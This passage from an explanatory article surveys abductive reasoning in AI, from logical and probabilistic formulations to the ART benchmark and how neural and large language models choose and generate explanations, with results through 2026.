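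Nordh and Zanuttini (2005), in *Propositional Abduction Is Almost Always Hard*, classified the possible languages for *T*, allowing hypotheses to deny facts as well as assert them. Unless P equals NP, which few expect, abduction has a polynomial algorithm only in the languages they call "affine of width 2". Such a language can express little more than that a statement is true, that it is false, or that two statements have the same or opposite truth values. It can't express "if it rained, the grass is wet", which leaves open whether the grass is wet when it did not rain.

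These results describe the worst case, and practical programs often do much better. In one method, an optimiser selects the set of assumptions with the lowest total penalty among those not yet ruled out. A satisfiability solver then searches for a situation in which *T* and those assumptions are true but the observation is false. If it finds one, a correct explanation must include at least one of the assumptions that are false in that situation, so the optimiser runs again with this extra requirement. Researchers know less about how much time the hard cases need. Lagerkvist, Maizia and Schmidt (2025) began to analyse this by the number of variables, and remark that comparably little is known about non-monotonic reasoning beyond the classic complexity results.

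### When no program can do the check

So far every statement has been a fixed unit, such as "it rained". First-order logic adds variables and the words "every" and "some", so one rule can cover all lawns, but no algorithm can check consistency in every case. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proved that no algorithm can decide, for every first-order statement, whether it is logically valid. An algorithm that could always check consistency would also decide validity, because a statement is valid exactly when its negation is inconsistent.

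In first-order logic, a program that lists all possible proofs in order will eventually reach a contradiction if there is one. If there is none, the program may run forever, and an observer can't tell while it runs whether a contradiction is still to come. The system can therefore reject any inconsistent hypothesis eventually, but it has no general way to confirm that a hypothesis is consistent.

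One solution is to restrict the world that the theory describes. Eiter, Gottlob and Leone (1995) studied theories whose rules allow exceptions in *Semantics and Complexity of Abduction from Default Theories*. They assumed that only the things named in the theory exist, and that different names refer to different things. Abduction is then decidable, but its complexity is exponentially higher than without variables, partly because each rule with variables stands for many rules without them. With 100 named people, a rule about any three of them stands for a million rules. The first assumption also doesn't suit burglaries, where the goal may be to infer a person whom nobody has named.

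### Ranking the explanations that remain

The consistency check rules out some hypotheses but does not rank the rest. In the 1980s, James Reggia and colleagues treated medical diagnosis as a set-covering problem. Each disease covers the symptoms it can cause, and an explanation is a set of diseases that together cover every symptom the patient has. The simplest way to rank explanations is to prefer the smallest set.

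Suppose a patient has a fever, a cough and a rash. Measles explains all three. Flu explains the fever and the cough, and an allergy explains the rash. The smallest explanation is measles, because it needs only one disease. But if 5% of patients have flu, 10% have the allergy and one in ten thousand has measles, then flu and the allergy together, if independent, have a probability of about 0.005, 50 times that of measles. The smallest explanation is the most probable only if all the diseases are about equally common, or if every one is so rare that two together are hardly ever worth considering.

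Assigning a penalty to each assumption is more flexible than counting assumptions. Jerry Hobbs and colleagues did this for language in "Interpretation as Abduction", first presented in 1988. They treated understanding a sentence as finding the best explanation of why it would be true. A program translates the sentence into logical statements, each with a penalty for assuming it without proof. The penalty is low for statements that convey new information and high for those that refer to something the listener should already know. The program can use rules to replace a high-penalty assumption with others that entail it, and it chooses the explanation with the lowest total penalty.

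Norvig and Wilensky (1990), in *A Critical Evaluation of Commensurable Abduction Models for Semantic Interpretation*, work through "The box is in the pen" with costs they chose themselves. Assuming outright that there is a box, that there is a pen and that one is in the other costs $10, $10 and $3, or $23 in total. Under a rule that a fenced enclosure is a pen, the program can assume the enclosure instead, which lowers the cost of the pen to $9. Under another rule, being "in" something requires an enclosure. The program has already assumed one, so that part is free and "in" costs only $1.80. The total falls to $20.80. Coherent interpretations therefore cost less, because an assumption used twice is charged only once.

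These prices had no agreed meaning, so nobody could say whether a given price was right. Charniak and Shimony (1990), in *Probabilistic Semantics for Cost Based Abduction*, supplied one by reading a cost as the negative logarithm of a probability:

$$\text{cost}(h) = -\log P(h)$$

Adding the negative logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the explanation with the lowest total is also the most probable. With natural logarithms, flu (3.0) and the allergy (2.3) total 5.3, while measles alone is 9.2, so the program now selects the two common diseases over the rare one.

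Charniak and Shimony proved that finding the cheapest proof is equivalent to a known problem on Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a diagram with arrows that usually run from causes to effects. Each node has a table giving the probability of its values for every combination of values of its direct causes. The probability of a complete state of affairs is the product of one entry from each table:

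$$P(v_1, \dots, v_n) = \prod_i P(v_i \mid \text{parents of } v_i)$$

The most probable explanation is the complete state with the highest probability among those that fit the evidence. Shimony and Charniak (1990), in *A New Algorithm for Finding MAP Assignments to Belief Networks*, find it by converting every probability table entry into a weight and searching for the lowest total weight. Continuing the search produces the next best explanations in order. The search takes time proportional to the size of the network when at most one path connects any two nodes, but exponential time in general.

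In this framework, a table entry of zero has an infinite cost, so a program looking for the lowest-cost explanation would never choose a contradictory one. Contradictory explanations simply rank last, and consistency needs no separate condition. But the network's builder still has to put the zeros in the tables. Merging the check with the ranking also doesn't remove the computational difficulty, because finding the lowest-cost state is NP-hard.

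The most probable complete state can also be misleading. Suppose that, given the mess, a thief has a probability of 60% and a breeze 40%, so the program reports the thief. Now add a detail nobody asked about to the network: whether the thief used the window or the door, with equal probability. Each complete story about a thief then has a probability of only 30%, so the program reports the breeze, although a thief is still more likely.

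Poole (1993), in *Probabilistic Horn abduction and Bayesian networks*, combined the logical and probabilistic approaches by starting with a logical system and attaching probabilities to the facts it can assume. He required these facts to be independent of one another and showed that such a system can still represent anything that a Bayesian network with discrete variables can. He recommends explaining a correlation by inventing a further hypothesis instead of recording the correlation directly. For example, rain could explain why two neighbours' lawns tend to be wet on the same mornings.

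### Why language researchers found these systems too rigid

Norvig and Wilensky agreed that a program needs a common scale for comparing explanations, but they thought one number was being used to measure too many things. When a magician pulls a rabbit out of a hat, "it appeared by magic" explains the event perfectly but has a very high assumption cost. "He slipped it in while nobody was looking" has a low one but leaves most of the trick unexplained. That may satisfy someone in the audience, but not a rival magician who wants to copy the trick. This difference resembles Lipton's distinction between lovely and likely explanations, and a single cost can't express it.

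Norvig and Wilensky's most telling example is the sentence "Mary said she had killed herself". In their version of Hobbs's system, a program can assume for $6 that Mary said it and that it is true, and stop there. If it goes further, it finds that Mary must be alive to speak but dead if she killed herself. These deeper assumptions also total $6, so any penalty for the contradiction makes the shallow interpretation cheaper, and the program gets the lowest total by stopping before it finds the contradiction. Norvig and Wilensky suggest making the program explain the obvious consequences of a sentence as well as the sentence itself. That would probably expose the contradiction, but someone has to decide which consequences are obvious, since working out all of them would take forever.

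Replacing penalties with probabilities solved some problems and created others. "Jack got a rope. He killed himself" suggests to nearly every reader that Jack hanged himself. A network that Charniak built with Robert Goldman gave hanging a probability of only 0.3. That is reasonable for two events that happened near each other, but too low for a story, because readers rely on the writer's choice of what to mention. Norvig and Wilensky then changed the story so that Jack was suicidal but also needed something to tie a mattress to his car. They roughly estimated that needing to tie down the mattress would make him about 500 times as likely to get a rope as wanting to die would, so the network would rate the mattress as a much more probable explanation. Most of the people they asked found the text confusing and couldn't choose between the two explanations.

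Always accepting the best-scoring explanation also causes problems. If a traffic officer says "don't – stop", a driver should notice the ambiguity rather than act on whichever reading scores slightly better. If John is wondering about lunch and runs into a restaurant as it starts to rain, he probably wants both to eat and to stay dry. As Norvig and Wilensky understood Hobbs's system, it would accept only one of these reasons.

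These systems also depended on rules that people wrote by hand, and it is hard to write complete rules for ordinary words. Hobbs's rules often included a catch-all condition called "etc", which stood for whatever the rule's author had not spelled out. The program could only assume this condition, and doing so counted against the explanation. By the early 2010s researchers had gathered enough formal knowledge from dictionaries and similar resources to run abduction on much larger collections of text. Even so, Bhagavatula and colleagues judged in 2019 that formal logic had proved "too rigid to generalize to the full complexity of natural language". They left observations and hypotheses as ordinary sentences and trained a model to compare them. With this approach nobody has to write *T*, but without *T* the program cannot prove that a hypothesis is inconsistent.

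## How do learned systems choose between explanations?

Bhagavatula and colleagues gave their models examples instead of the theory *T*. Each story in their dataset, ART, comes with sentences that people wrote to fill its missing middle, some deliberately bad. A model trained on ART learns to give higher scores to the sentences that people accepted as explanations.

### How ART was built

The stories come from ROCStories, a large collection of five-sentence stories. Bhagavatula and colleagues kept the first sentence of each story as the earlier observation, *O*₁, and the last as the later observation, *O*₂. They paid online workers to write a new middle. Each worker read the two observations and answered the question "What happened in-between?" in fewer than ten words. They wrote as simply as if talking to a child and left out unnecessary details.

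Other workers changed up to five words (four in the paper's appendix) in the middle sentence of a completed story to make the story unlikely or inconsistent. They had to stay on the subject, so in a story about doctors they could mention a diagnosis but not aliens. Small edits keep the good and bad sentences similar in style and vocabulary.

The training set has 17,801 pairs of observations, with about 72,000 plausible hypotheses and 167,000 spoiled ones. The development set, which researchers use to compare versions of a system, has 1,532 pairs of observations, and the test set has 3,059. Each pair in these two sets has one plausible and one spoiled hypothesis. The αNLI task is to pick the plausible one, so guessing scores about 50%.

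People who write wrong answers often leave patterns in them by accident. If workers tended to spoil sentences by adding "not", for example, a system could do well just by avoiding "not". Bhagavatula and colleagues checked for such patterns with BERT, a neural network that Google trained to fill in missing words and that researchers usually fine-tune as a classifier. BERT scored over 88% on the original pairs, so they made the pairs harder by a procedure called adversarial filtering:

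1. Split the stories at random into two parts and train BERT on one part.
2. Have BERT score both hypotheses for each story in the other part.
3. Where BERT prefers the right hypothesis, swap in two others written for the same story that BERT finds harder to tell apart.
4. Repeat for 50 rounds, making fewer swaps in the later ones.

This filtering cut BERT's accuracy by about 20 points. It also made BERT's score a poor measure of how hard ART is, because the remaining pairs are hard for BERT in particular. GPT, an early OpenAI language model, scored 63.1% on the pairs filtered with BERT. When Bhagavatula and colleagues filtered with GPT instead, GPT fell to 52.6% and BERT scored 72.0%.

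### The scoring rule

The goal in αNLI is to choose the hypothesis *h* that is most probable given both observations. Bayes' rule, with *O*₁ taken as known throughout, gives:

$$P(h \mid O_1, O_2) = \frac{P(O_2 \mid h, O_1) \times P(h \mid O_1)}{P(O_2 \mid O_1)}$$

The denominator is the same for both hypotheses, so it drops out of the comparison:

$$P(h \mid O_1, O_2) \propto P(O_2 \mid h, O_1) \times P(h \mid O_1)$$

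The last factor is the prior of *h* given the beginning of the story, and the other is the likelihood of the ending. If *h* contradicts either observation, one of these factors should be close to zero, provided the model estimates them well.

Bhagavatula and colleagues compared this rule with simpler versions. One of them, the "linear chain", replaces *P*(*O*₂ | *h*, *O*₁) with *P*(*O*₂ | *h*), so it uses both observations but never in the same term.

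Their example is about Carl, who goes to a store desperate for flour tortillas and leaves very frustrated. One hypothesis is that the cashier was rude. The other, the correct one, is that the store had corn tortillas but no flour ones. With invented numbers, the two rules work out like this:

| | Rude cashier | No flour tortillas |
|---|---|---|
| Prior, *P*(*h* \| *O*₁) | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Likelihood for any shopper, *P*(*O*₂ \| *h*) | 0.5 | 0.05 |
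| Linear chain score | 0.010 | 0.001 |
| Likelihood for Carl, *P*(*O*₂ \| *h*, *O*₁) | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Full score | 0.010 | 0.018 |

Few shoppers care which tortillas a store carries, so the linear chain selects the cashier as the explanation. The "fully connected" model uses the full rule and can factor in what Carl came for.

BERT doesn't estimate any of these probabilities separately. Instead, fine-tuning trains it to give the better hypothesis a higher score. Bhagavatula and colleagues imposed each set of assumptions by choosing which sentences BERT processed together. For the linear chain, they added a score for the beginning and the hypothesis to a score for the hypothesis and the ending. For the fully connected model, they gave BERT all three sentences together.

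### The 2019 results

These are the test scores from 2019, averaged over five training runs for each version of BERT:

| What the system could use | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing (random choice) | 50.4% |
| The hypotheses only | 59.5% |
| The hypotheses and the beginning | 63.5% |
| The hypotheses and the ending | 66.6% |
| Both observations, separately (linear chain) | 68.9% |
| Both observations, together (fully connected) | 68.6% |
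| People, by majority vote | 91.4% |

BERT beat chance by nine points without being given the story. Some of that advantage may come from leftover patterns in the workers' edits, but some is legitimate, because certain events are unlikely in any story. The best model scored only about two points higher than one that wasn't given the beginning.

The 68.9% is attributed to the fully connected model in the paper's text but to the linear chain in its results table. The difference between the two models' scores is too small to matter. On the pairs filtered with GPT, however, the fully connected model did clearly better, scoring 72.0% to the linear chain's 65.3%. Reading the observations together probably did help, but this doesn't show in the final dataset because the fully connected BERT was used to filter it.

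A system that scored 88.9% on the older entailment task reached only 58.8% when Bhagavatula and colleagues retrained it on ART. More stories of the same kind would not have closed the gap between BERT and people, since BERT stopped improving after about 10,000 training examples. It did best on hypotheses containing words about emotions (72.6%), where people did worst (86.9%). It did poorly on those about numbers (56.8%), although that group had only 44 items.

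### Better models and better training

Most of the later improvement came from replacing BERT. On the public leaderboard, the large version of BERT scored 66.75%, and RoBERTa, a similar network with longer and better-tuned training, scored 83.91%. The filtering, which was aimed at BERT, may explain part of that difference.

In *L2R2*, Zhu, Pang and colleagues (2020) trained models to rank all of a story's hypotheses instead of treating one of a pair as true and the other as false. They argued that competing hypotheses may differ only in how probable they are, since a thief, a cat, a gale or an earthquake could each leave a house in a mess. Each story had about 13 hypotheses on average, of which four were plausible.

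One way to do this is to compare hypotheses in pairs. If the model gives a plausible hypothesis the score *s*₊ and a spoiled one the score *s*₋, the penalty during training is:

$$\log\left(1 + e^{-(s_+ - s_-)}\right)$$

The penalty is about 0.13 when the plausible hypothesis is two points ahead and 2.13 when it is two points behind. Another method converts the scores of the whole list into shares that add up to one and penalises the model for departing from the target shares. Methods that used the whole list mostly did better. The best ones raised BERT from 67.75% to 73.30% on the development set and RoBERTa from 85.64% to 88.45%. On the test set, RoBERTa with ranking reached 86.81%.

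Ranking also made the model less overconfident. In one story, Tili wants to escape from prison, and guards stop the attempt. The answer labeled correct is that Tili ran for the gate one night, and the alternative is that Doug formulated a plan. BERT with ordinary training gave Doug's plan a probability of 99.8%, while BERT with ranking gave Tili's run 59%. Zhu and colleagues had no graded judgments to train on, so they set each target by how often a sentence appeared in ART as the plausible option. The training data therefore did not directly show, for example, that a cat is a better explanation than an earthquake.

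Other researchers added commonsense knowledge from outside ART. One source is ATOMIC, a collection of if-then statements about everyday events, such as what someone needs to do beforehand and how others feel afterwards. Kaixin Ma and colleagues trained a model on artificial multiple-choice questions made from such collections. *Abductive Commonsense Reasoning Exploiting Mutually Exclusive Explanations* (Zhao, Chiu and colleagues, 2023) reports that this method scored between 70.0% and 70.8% on αNLI without using any of ART's answers, compared with 65.5% for an earlier RoBERTa system. Knowledge helped less when answers were available. The best system in the comparison that used both reached 87.3%, compared with 85.6% for RoBERTa with answers alone.

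A system can also approximate the likelihood in the scoring rule by generating what might happen next. In *Generating Hypothetical Events for Abductive Inference* (2021), a language model writes a possible next event for each hypothesis, and the system picks the hypothesis whose event is closest to the actual ending. For Carl, "he went home without the tortillas he needed" would be closer to his frustration than most events that follow from an ordinary chat with a cashier. A person can read the generated events, which makes the choice easier to inspect. The language model learned from text drawn from ROCStories, which also supplied ART's observations, so it may do worse on other kinds of text.

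The order in which a story's sentences are presented can also affect a model's choice. *Self-Consistent Narrative Prompts on Abductive Natural Language Inference* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) presents the sentences in both chronological and reverse order, and uses consistency across these versions to guide the model. This differs from logical consistency, because a model can make the same choice in every order and still choose a hypothesis that contradicts the story.

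More recently, researchers have begun to use ART to test more general training methods. *CEDAR-GRPO* (2026) trains models for abduction in general using reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to rewards for its answers. Its tests include ART's multiple-choice task.

### Learning without being told the answers

Zhao and colleagues asked whether a model could learn to choose explanations without labels showing which ones are plausible. They distrusted such labels because people often disagree about them. When five annotators checked the explanations in a related dataset, they disagreed on 62% of 1,365 cases. Zhao and colleagues' method, LiPoR, assumes only that some explanations in a set are right and that these rule out others.

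LiPoR starts with BART, a language model that can write text. BART reads the beginning of a story and one hypothesis, and returns the probability of the ending, *P*(*O*₂ | *h*, *O*₁). Zhao and colleagues give all the hypotheses for a story the same prior, so the posterior of each is its share of the total likelihood:

$$P(h_i \mid O_1, O_2) = \frac{P(O_2 \mid h_i, O_1)}{\sum_j P(O_2 \mid h_j, O_1)}$$

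With equal priors, the same rule would select the trained monkey as the explanation for the mess in Jenny's house. Assuming equal priors probably does less harm in ART, because the instructions to workers kept out most explanations that far-fetched.

The simplest way to train BART without labels is to make the endings as probable as possible, averaged over the hypotheses:

$$L = \log \sum_i P(O_2 \mid h_i, O_1) \times P(h_i \mid O_1)$$

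A hypothesis that makes the ending more probable has more influence on this training. But BART can also raise *L* by learning to assign the ending a higher probability under either hypothesis, and this is roughly what happened. The two posteriors stayed close to 50% each, and accuracy was only 57.4%.

Zhao and colleagues therefore added a penalty for indecision, based on entropy, a measure of how evenly probability is spread:

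$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Here *p*ᵢ is the posterior of hypothesis *i*. With two hypotheses, *H* is 0.69 when they have 50% each, 0.33 when they have 90% and 10%, and zero when one has 100%. Training now maximises $L - \lambda H$, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. If a set contains *m* right explanations, the larger of *H* and ln *m* replaces *H* in the penalty, so lowering *H* below ln *m* doesn't reduce the penalty further. In ART, *m* is 1.

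The penalty pushes the model to prefer one hypothesis but doesn't determine which. That choice has to depend on how well each hypothesis predicts the ending, and BART must have learned most of what it needs to compare them before this training began. In one story, the narrator loves long warm showers and so takes two a day. Without the penalty, BART gave 50.3% to "Showers make me sleepy" and 49.7% to "Doing what you love is important". With the penalty, it gave the second 94%.

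| Method | Uses ART's answers? | αNLI accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BART with no further training | No | 50.96% |
| BART trained without the penalty | No | 57.40% |
| GPT-3 with no further training | No | 67.54% |
| LiPoR (BART trained with the penalty) | No | 71.56% |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | Yes | 85.60% |

On all five other test sets Zhao and colleagues tried, LiPoR also beat the other methods that used neither labels nor outside knowledge. On αNLI, it did slightly better than the knowledge-based methods trained without labels.

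Although LiPoR was trained without labels, it still relied on human work. People wrote the candidates and made sure that each pair had one good explanation and one bad one. When Zhao and colleagues had GPT-3 write the candidates instead, LiPoR's accuracy fell to 57.50%, ten points below what GPT-3 scored by itself on the original task.

The exclusivity also comes more from the test than from the world, since Carl could meet a rude cashier in a store that has run out of flour tortillas. Because the dataset's format guarantees a single answer, LiPoR assumes that two hypotheses conflict, whereas a logic program would derive the conflict from their content. LiPoR's training still allows ties. In one story, Mike doesn't study for a test and the teacher ends up disappointed. One hypothesis is that Mike was normally a good student, and the other is that everyone except Mike failed. LiPoR gave them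 50% each, while the RoBERTa model trained on labels gave the first 100%.

### Scores in 2026

Current language models can do the task from a prompt, without fine-tuning on ART. In their April 2026 survey, Salimi and colleagues tested eleven models, and GPT-5.4 and the much older GPT-4o tied for first at 87.2%. Size made a large difference among weaker models. Scores in the Qwen2.5 family rose from 65.8% with 3 billion parameters to 83.6% with 72 billion. The survey used restricted subsets for some tests, so Salimi and colleagues advise against close comparison with other studies. Even so, 87.2% is about what Zhu and colleagues got from a fine-tuned RoBERTa in 2020.

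In November 2026, *AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues, 2026) reported higher scores for newer models on ART, which was part of a much larger collection of tasks. Gemini-3.8-Flash scored 94.0% when answering directly. GPT-5.6-Luna scored 88.0% that way and 93.3% when it wrote out its reasoning first. Jev, a commercial decision system that returns a choice and probabilities instead of text, scored 86.7%.

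These figures come from only 50 stories, each attempted three times, so one story accounts for two percentage points. The 95% confidence interval around a score of 94% is about 84% to 98%. The results are therefore compatible with anything from no progress since GPT-4o to a nearly perfect score.

The same benchmark has a version of ART in which a model may select more than one hypothesis and gets credit only if its selection is exactly right. Average accuracy across the models was 75.0% in this version, against about 84% when they had to pick exactly one. Some of the models' success at choosing the better explanation evidently depends on being limited to one choice.

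### How high a score can mean anything

The usual human benchmark for ART, 91.4%, is the score of a majority vote. Bhagavatula and colleagues showed each item to several workers (three according to their main text, seven according to their appendix) and counted the majority's choice. Voting cancels out many individual mistakes, so the majority should score higher than most of the individual workers.

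Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, measured individual performance. The 120 participants each answered 40 questions, covering 160 items from the test set in total, and averaged 78.8%. In one item, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and later "they" have to make something seem like part of the act. After a moment's thought, most readers can probably see that a phone ringing during a performance explains this better than Alec jumping up in front of everyone.

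If people made mistakes independently and each was right 78.8% of the time, a majority of three would be right 88% of the time and a majority of seven 96%. The published 91.4% lies between these, so the two human figures are compatible. They are not strictly comparable, because Arthur asked people to answer quickly and used only items whose two hypotheses were almost equally long, which removes length as a possible clue.

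Arthur also gave the 160 items to eight language models, which all scored higher than the average person, from 82.5% (GPT-OSS-120B) to 89.4% (DeepSeek-R1). ART has been public for years, so some of its items may be in the models' training data. Arthur thinks memorisation is unlikely to explain the scores, because models and people tended to fail on the same items, but can't rule it out.

On the items that at least three quarters of the models got wrong, people were right 48.7% of the time, no better than chance. Such items could be very difficult or have no clearly better answer. *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (Nie, Zhou and Bansal, 2020) provides evidence for the second possibility. The researchers screened out careless workers and collected 100 new judgments on each of the 1,532 items in ART's development set. On most items, people either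 nearly all agreed or were close to evenly split. The models of the time, including BERT and RoBERTa, were almost perfect on items where people agreed but barely better than chance where they didn't.

Nie and colleagues also found that the majority answer among the 100 people differed from the gold answer on 10.64% of the items. A system that always chose the explanation most people find more plausible would therefore score about 89.4% on the development set. If the test set is similar, the best models are near that score, and a system that scores well above it must be matching the gold answer on stories where most people prefer the other explanation.

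## How do learned systems write an explanation from scratch?

ART's second task, αNLG, gives a system the two observations from a story but no candidate explanations, so the system has to write the middle of the story itself.

Bhagavatula and colleagues treat this as conditional generation, which means writing text whose probability depends on a given input. A language model estimates the probability of each word of the hypothesis from the two observations and the words already written. Training reduces the following loss on the explanations that ART's workers wrote:

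$$L = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1}, O_1, O_2, K)$$

*K* is optional background knowledge, such as commonsense statements about the events. *L* is the negative logarithm of the probability of the whole sentence. If the model gives the three words of "a thief came" probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.2, the sentence has a probability of 0.01 and a loss of 4.6.

This loss only measures how well the model predicts one worker's sentence. If the worker wrote about a thief, a model that predicted a dog gets a high loss, even if a dog would explain the mess just as well. ART's training set reduces this problem a little, because it has about four plausible hypotheses for each pair of observations.

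### Why the ending is hard to use

Language models write from left to right, but the explanation comes before the ending of the story. In an example from *Back to the Future* (2020), Ray makes his daughter a swing and later runs to make sure she is okay. A model that continues from the first sentence will probably write that she loved the swing, because that is what usually happens next.

The αNLI scoring rule, which multiplies the prior of a hypothesis by the likelihood of the ending, is hard to apply when a model writes the hypothesis from left to right. The model can use the prior to choose each word, but it can compute the likelihood of the ending only once the hypothesis is complete, so the likelihood cannot guide its choice of the first word.

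The simplest solution is to put both observations before the hypothesis, so the model reads the ending before it starts writing. But stories are rarely written in that order, so early models had to learn the format from examples.

### GPT-2 and borrowed common sense

Bhagavatula and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, on observations followed by hypotheses. They also tried adding knowledge from COMET, a model trained on the if-then statements in the ATOMIC dataset. COMET takes an event and generates nine kinds of inference about it, such as why someone did it and how others feel afterwards.

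They gave GPT-2 these inferences in two ways. One was to put them before the observations as text. The other was to supply them as embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent text inside a neural network. With nine inferences for each observation, GPT-2 received 18 extra embeddings per story. Online workers then judged whether each hypothesis explained the observations:

| Source of the hypothesis | Judged valid |
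|---|---|
| GPT-2, fine-tuned | 42.3% |
| GPT-2, fine-tuned, with COMET's inferences as text | 38.3% |
| GPT-2, fine-tuned, with COMET's inferences as embeddings | 44.6% |
| People | 96.0% |

Adding COMET's knowledge as embeddings made little difference, and adding it as text seems to have made the results worse, perhaps because the 18 extra phrases made it harder for the model to use the two sentences that mattered.

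### Revising a draft to fit the ending

*Back to the Future* introduced DeLorean, a method that uses GPT-2 without any training on ART. It repeatedly revises a draft so that the draft fits both ends of the story:

1. GPT-2 reads the beginning and drafts 15 tokens. At each position, DeLorean keeps a score for every token in the vocabulary, not only for the winner.
2. In the backward pass, GPT-2 computes how probable the real ending is after the beginning and the draft. DeLorean then changes the scores in the direction that makes the ending more probable. GPT-2's parameters stay the same.
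3. In the forward pass, GPT-2 moves from left to right and scores each position again, based on the beginning and the revised positions before it. DeLorean mixes these forward scores with the backward ones.
4. DeLorean turns the mixed scores into a sentence, saves it as a candidate and goes back to step 2.
5. After a set number of rounds, BERT selects the candidate that connects best with both observations.

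DeLorean works with scores because they can change gradually, while a word is either replaced or not. For a token at position *n*, the mixed score is:

$$y_n = \gamma \, y_n^{\text{forward}} + (1 - \gamma) \, y_n^{\text{backward}}$$

Suppose that after "Ray's daughter", the forward pass scores "laughed" at 3 and "fell" at 1, while the backward pass scores them at 1 and 4. With γ at 0.5, the combined scores are 2 for "laughed" and 2.5 for "fell", so the draft now uses "fell". The forward and backward passes roughly correspond to the prior and the likelihood in the scoring rule.

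Workers rated the coherence of the hypotheses for 100 stories, on a scale converted to run from 0 to 1:

| System | With the beginning | With the ending | With both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, not fine-tuned | 0.233 | 0.103 | 0.108 |
| The same, with BERT choosing from 20 attempts | 0.474 | 0.238 | 0.236 |
| DeLorean | 0.522 | 0.325 | 0.297 |
| GPT-2, fine-tuned on ART | 0.510 | 0.375 | 0.314 |
| People | 0.879 | 0.823 | 0.783 |

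DeLorean came close to the fine-tuned model without using any of ART's explanations. But much of the improvement came from selection, since using BERT to choose from 20 ordinary attempts was enough to more than double GPT-2's overall score. Every system's explanations fitted the ending much less well than the beginning, while the difference was small for explanations written by people. When workers compared DeLorean's explanations directly with human ones, they preferred the human explanation 86% of the time and DeLorean's 3% of the time.

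In 2022 Lianhui Qin, Sean Welleck and colleagues replaced the alternating passes with a single measure called energy. Their method, COLD, adds up weighted penalties for a draft *y*. In abduction, the energy *E*(*y*) is high if the draft reads badly after the beginning, makes the ending improbable or shares few key words with the ending. COLD treats low-energy drafts as more probable:

$$P(y) \propto e^{-E(y)}$$

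To draw a draft from this distribution, COLD starts with a set of token scores and repeats one update many times:

$$y \leftarrow y - \eta \nabla E(y) + \varepsilon$$

The middle term moves all positions at once towards lower energy, and η sets the size of the step. The last term, ε, is random noise, so separate runs can arrive at different explanations. COLD then converts the scores into words, using only tokens to which the language model assigns high probability at each position.

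A designer can add a requirement to COLD by adding another penalty, but none of the penalties above tests for contradictions. A draft that contradicts the story gets a high energy only if the language model assigns the text a low probability.

Both methods need many passes through the model for each sentence. They also need access to the model's internal calculations, which companies usually don't give users of their commercial models.

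### What large models changed

Larger models made these methods mostly unnecessary for short stories. Given a prompt with both observations and a few worked examples, they can write a middle that fits. In *UNcommonsense Reasoning* (2023), Zhao, Chiu and colleagues had workers check explanations that GPT-3 and GPT-4 wrote this way for αNLG. The workers judged that 94% of GPT-3's explanations and 97% of GPT-4's made the ending more likely, and that nearly all were possible given the beginning. The 2019 workers answered a differently worded question, but wording alone probably can't explain a rise from 45% to over 90%.

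In their April 2026 survey, Salimi and colleagues describe two main ways of prompting for abduction. One divides the work into steps, so that the model reads the observations, proposes several hypotheses and then compares them. The other tells the model what to look for, such as consistency or simplicity.

### Explaining unlikely outcomes

ART's stories are mostly ordinary. When GPT-4 rated how likely each ending was given the beginning, it put only 20.8% of αNLG's endings in the two least likely of five categories. A model can therefore do well by writing what usually happens between the beginning and the ending.

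Zhao and colleagues built the UNcommonsense dataset to test explanations of less likely outcomes. In one story, Scott cooks enough tacos to share with a friend, who is so offended that he asks Scott to leave. A worker explained that Scott knew his friend was a strict vegetarian but told him the tacos contained beef only after they had eaten.

Probability theory limits how ordinary such an explanation can be. The outcome must be at least as probable as the explanation and the outcome together, so:

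$$P(h \mid O_1) \le \frac{P(O_2 \mid O_1)}{P(O_2 \mid h, O_1)}$$

If an outcome has a probability of 2% and an explanation raises it to 80%, the explanation's prior probability was at most 2.5%. The model therefore has to write something it would rarely write after the same beginning, but that isn't absurd.

The dataset has 20,947 pairs of a situation and an unlikely outcome. Of these, 3,539 combine a story from ROCStories with the wrong ending from a multiple-choice test. The other 17,408 start from SocialIQA, a set of questions about social situations. Their outcomes are either wrong answers to those questions or improbable outcomes that GPT-4 was prompted to write.

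Zhao and colleagues paid 156 workers to write about 41,700 explanations. Each had to be relevant to the situation and the outcome, contradict neither, make sense on its own and make the outcome an obvious next step. Workers could also report that an outcome was impossible to explain, and the researchers removed the outcome if more than half of the workers who saw it agreed. GPT-4 wrote its own explanations and also added detail to the workers' explanations.

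In one story, the electricity goes off as a band begins to play and nobody can see where they are, but the outcome is that people danced in a well-lit room. GPT-4 proposed that someone in the audience lit the room with a powerful flashlight while the band played acoustically, which is detailed but far-fetched. A worker wrote only that they suddenly found the light switch. GPT-4 expanded this into a story in which the band's manager finds the circuit breaker and restores the power. This version keeps the worker's simple idea that the lights came back on and explains how it happened.

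Workers who had written good explanations for the dataset also compared explanations from three sources with GPT-4's own, for 500 situations from each half of the dataset. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each side won, and the rest were ties:

| Source compared with GPT-4's own explanation | Social situations: source / GPT-4 | Stories: source / GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | 30.8 / 32.4 | 19.2 / 42.6 |
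| Workers, expanded by GPT-4 | 43.2 / 20.0 | 28.4 / 23.0 |
| GPT-4, revised by GPT-4 | 33.8 / 21.2 | 26.4 / 28.2 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that people contributed more varied ideas and GPT-4 contributed the detail. The data fit this, but the raters may partly have rewarded length, since the expanded explanations averaged about 78 tokens, while GPT-4's own averaged 38 for stories and 26 for social situations. The workers had also received fuller instructions than GPT-4. When GPT-4 was given the same instructions, the expanded explanations still won 44% to 21% on social situations, but the two were nearly tied on stories, at 35% to 34%.

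By 2026 the best model no longer seemed to need a person's idea to start from. In Salimi and colleagues' survey, GPT-5.4 beat the workers' explanations in 84.0% of comparisons and the expanded ones in 61.5%. None of the other ten models beat the expanded ones more than 41.0% of the time. A language model judged these comparisons, so the percentages are not directly comparable with the 2023 ratings.

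### Training on more than good examples

Fine-tuning on good explanations has a weakness called exposure bias. In training, the model always continues text from a good explanation. When it writes by itself, it has to continue its own text, including mistakes it was never trained to recover from.

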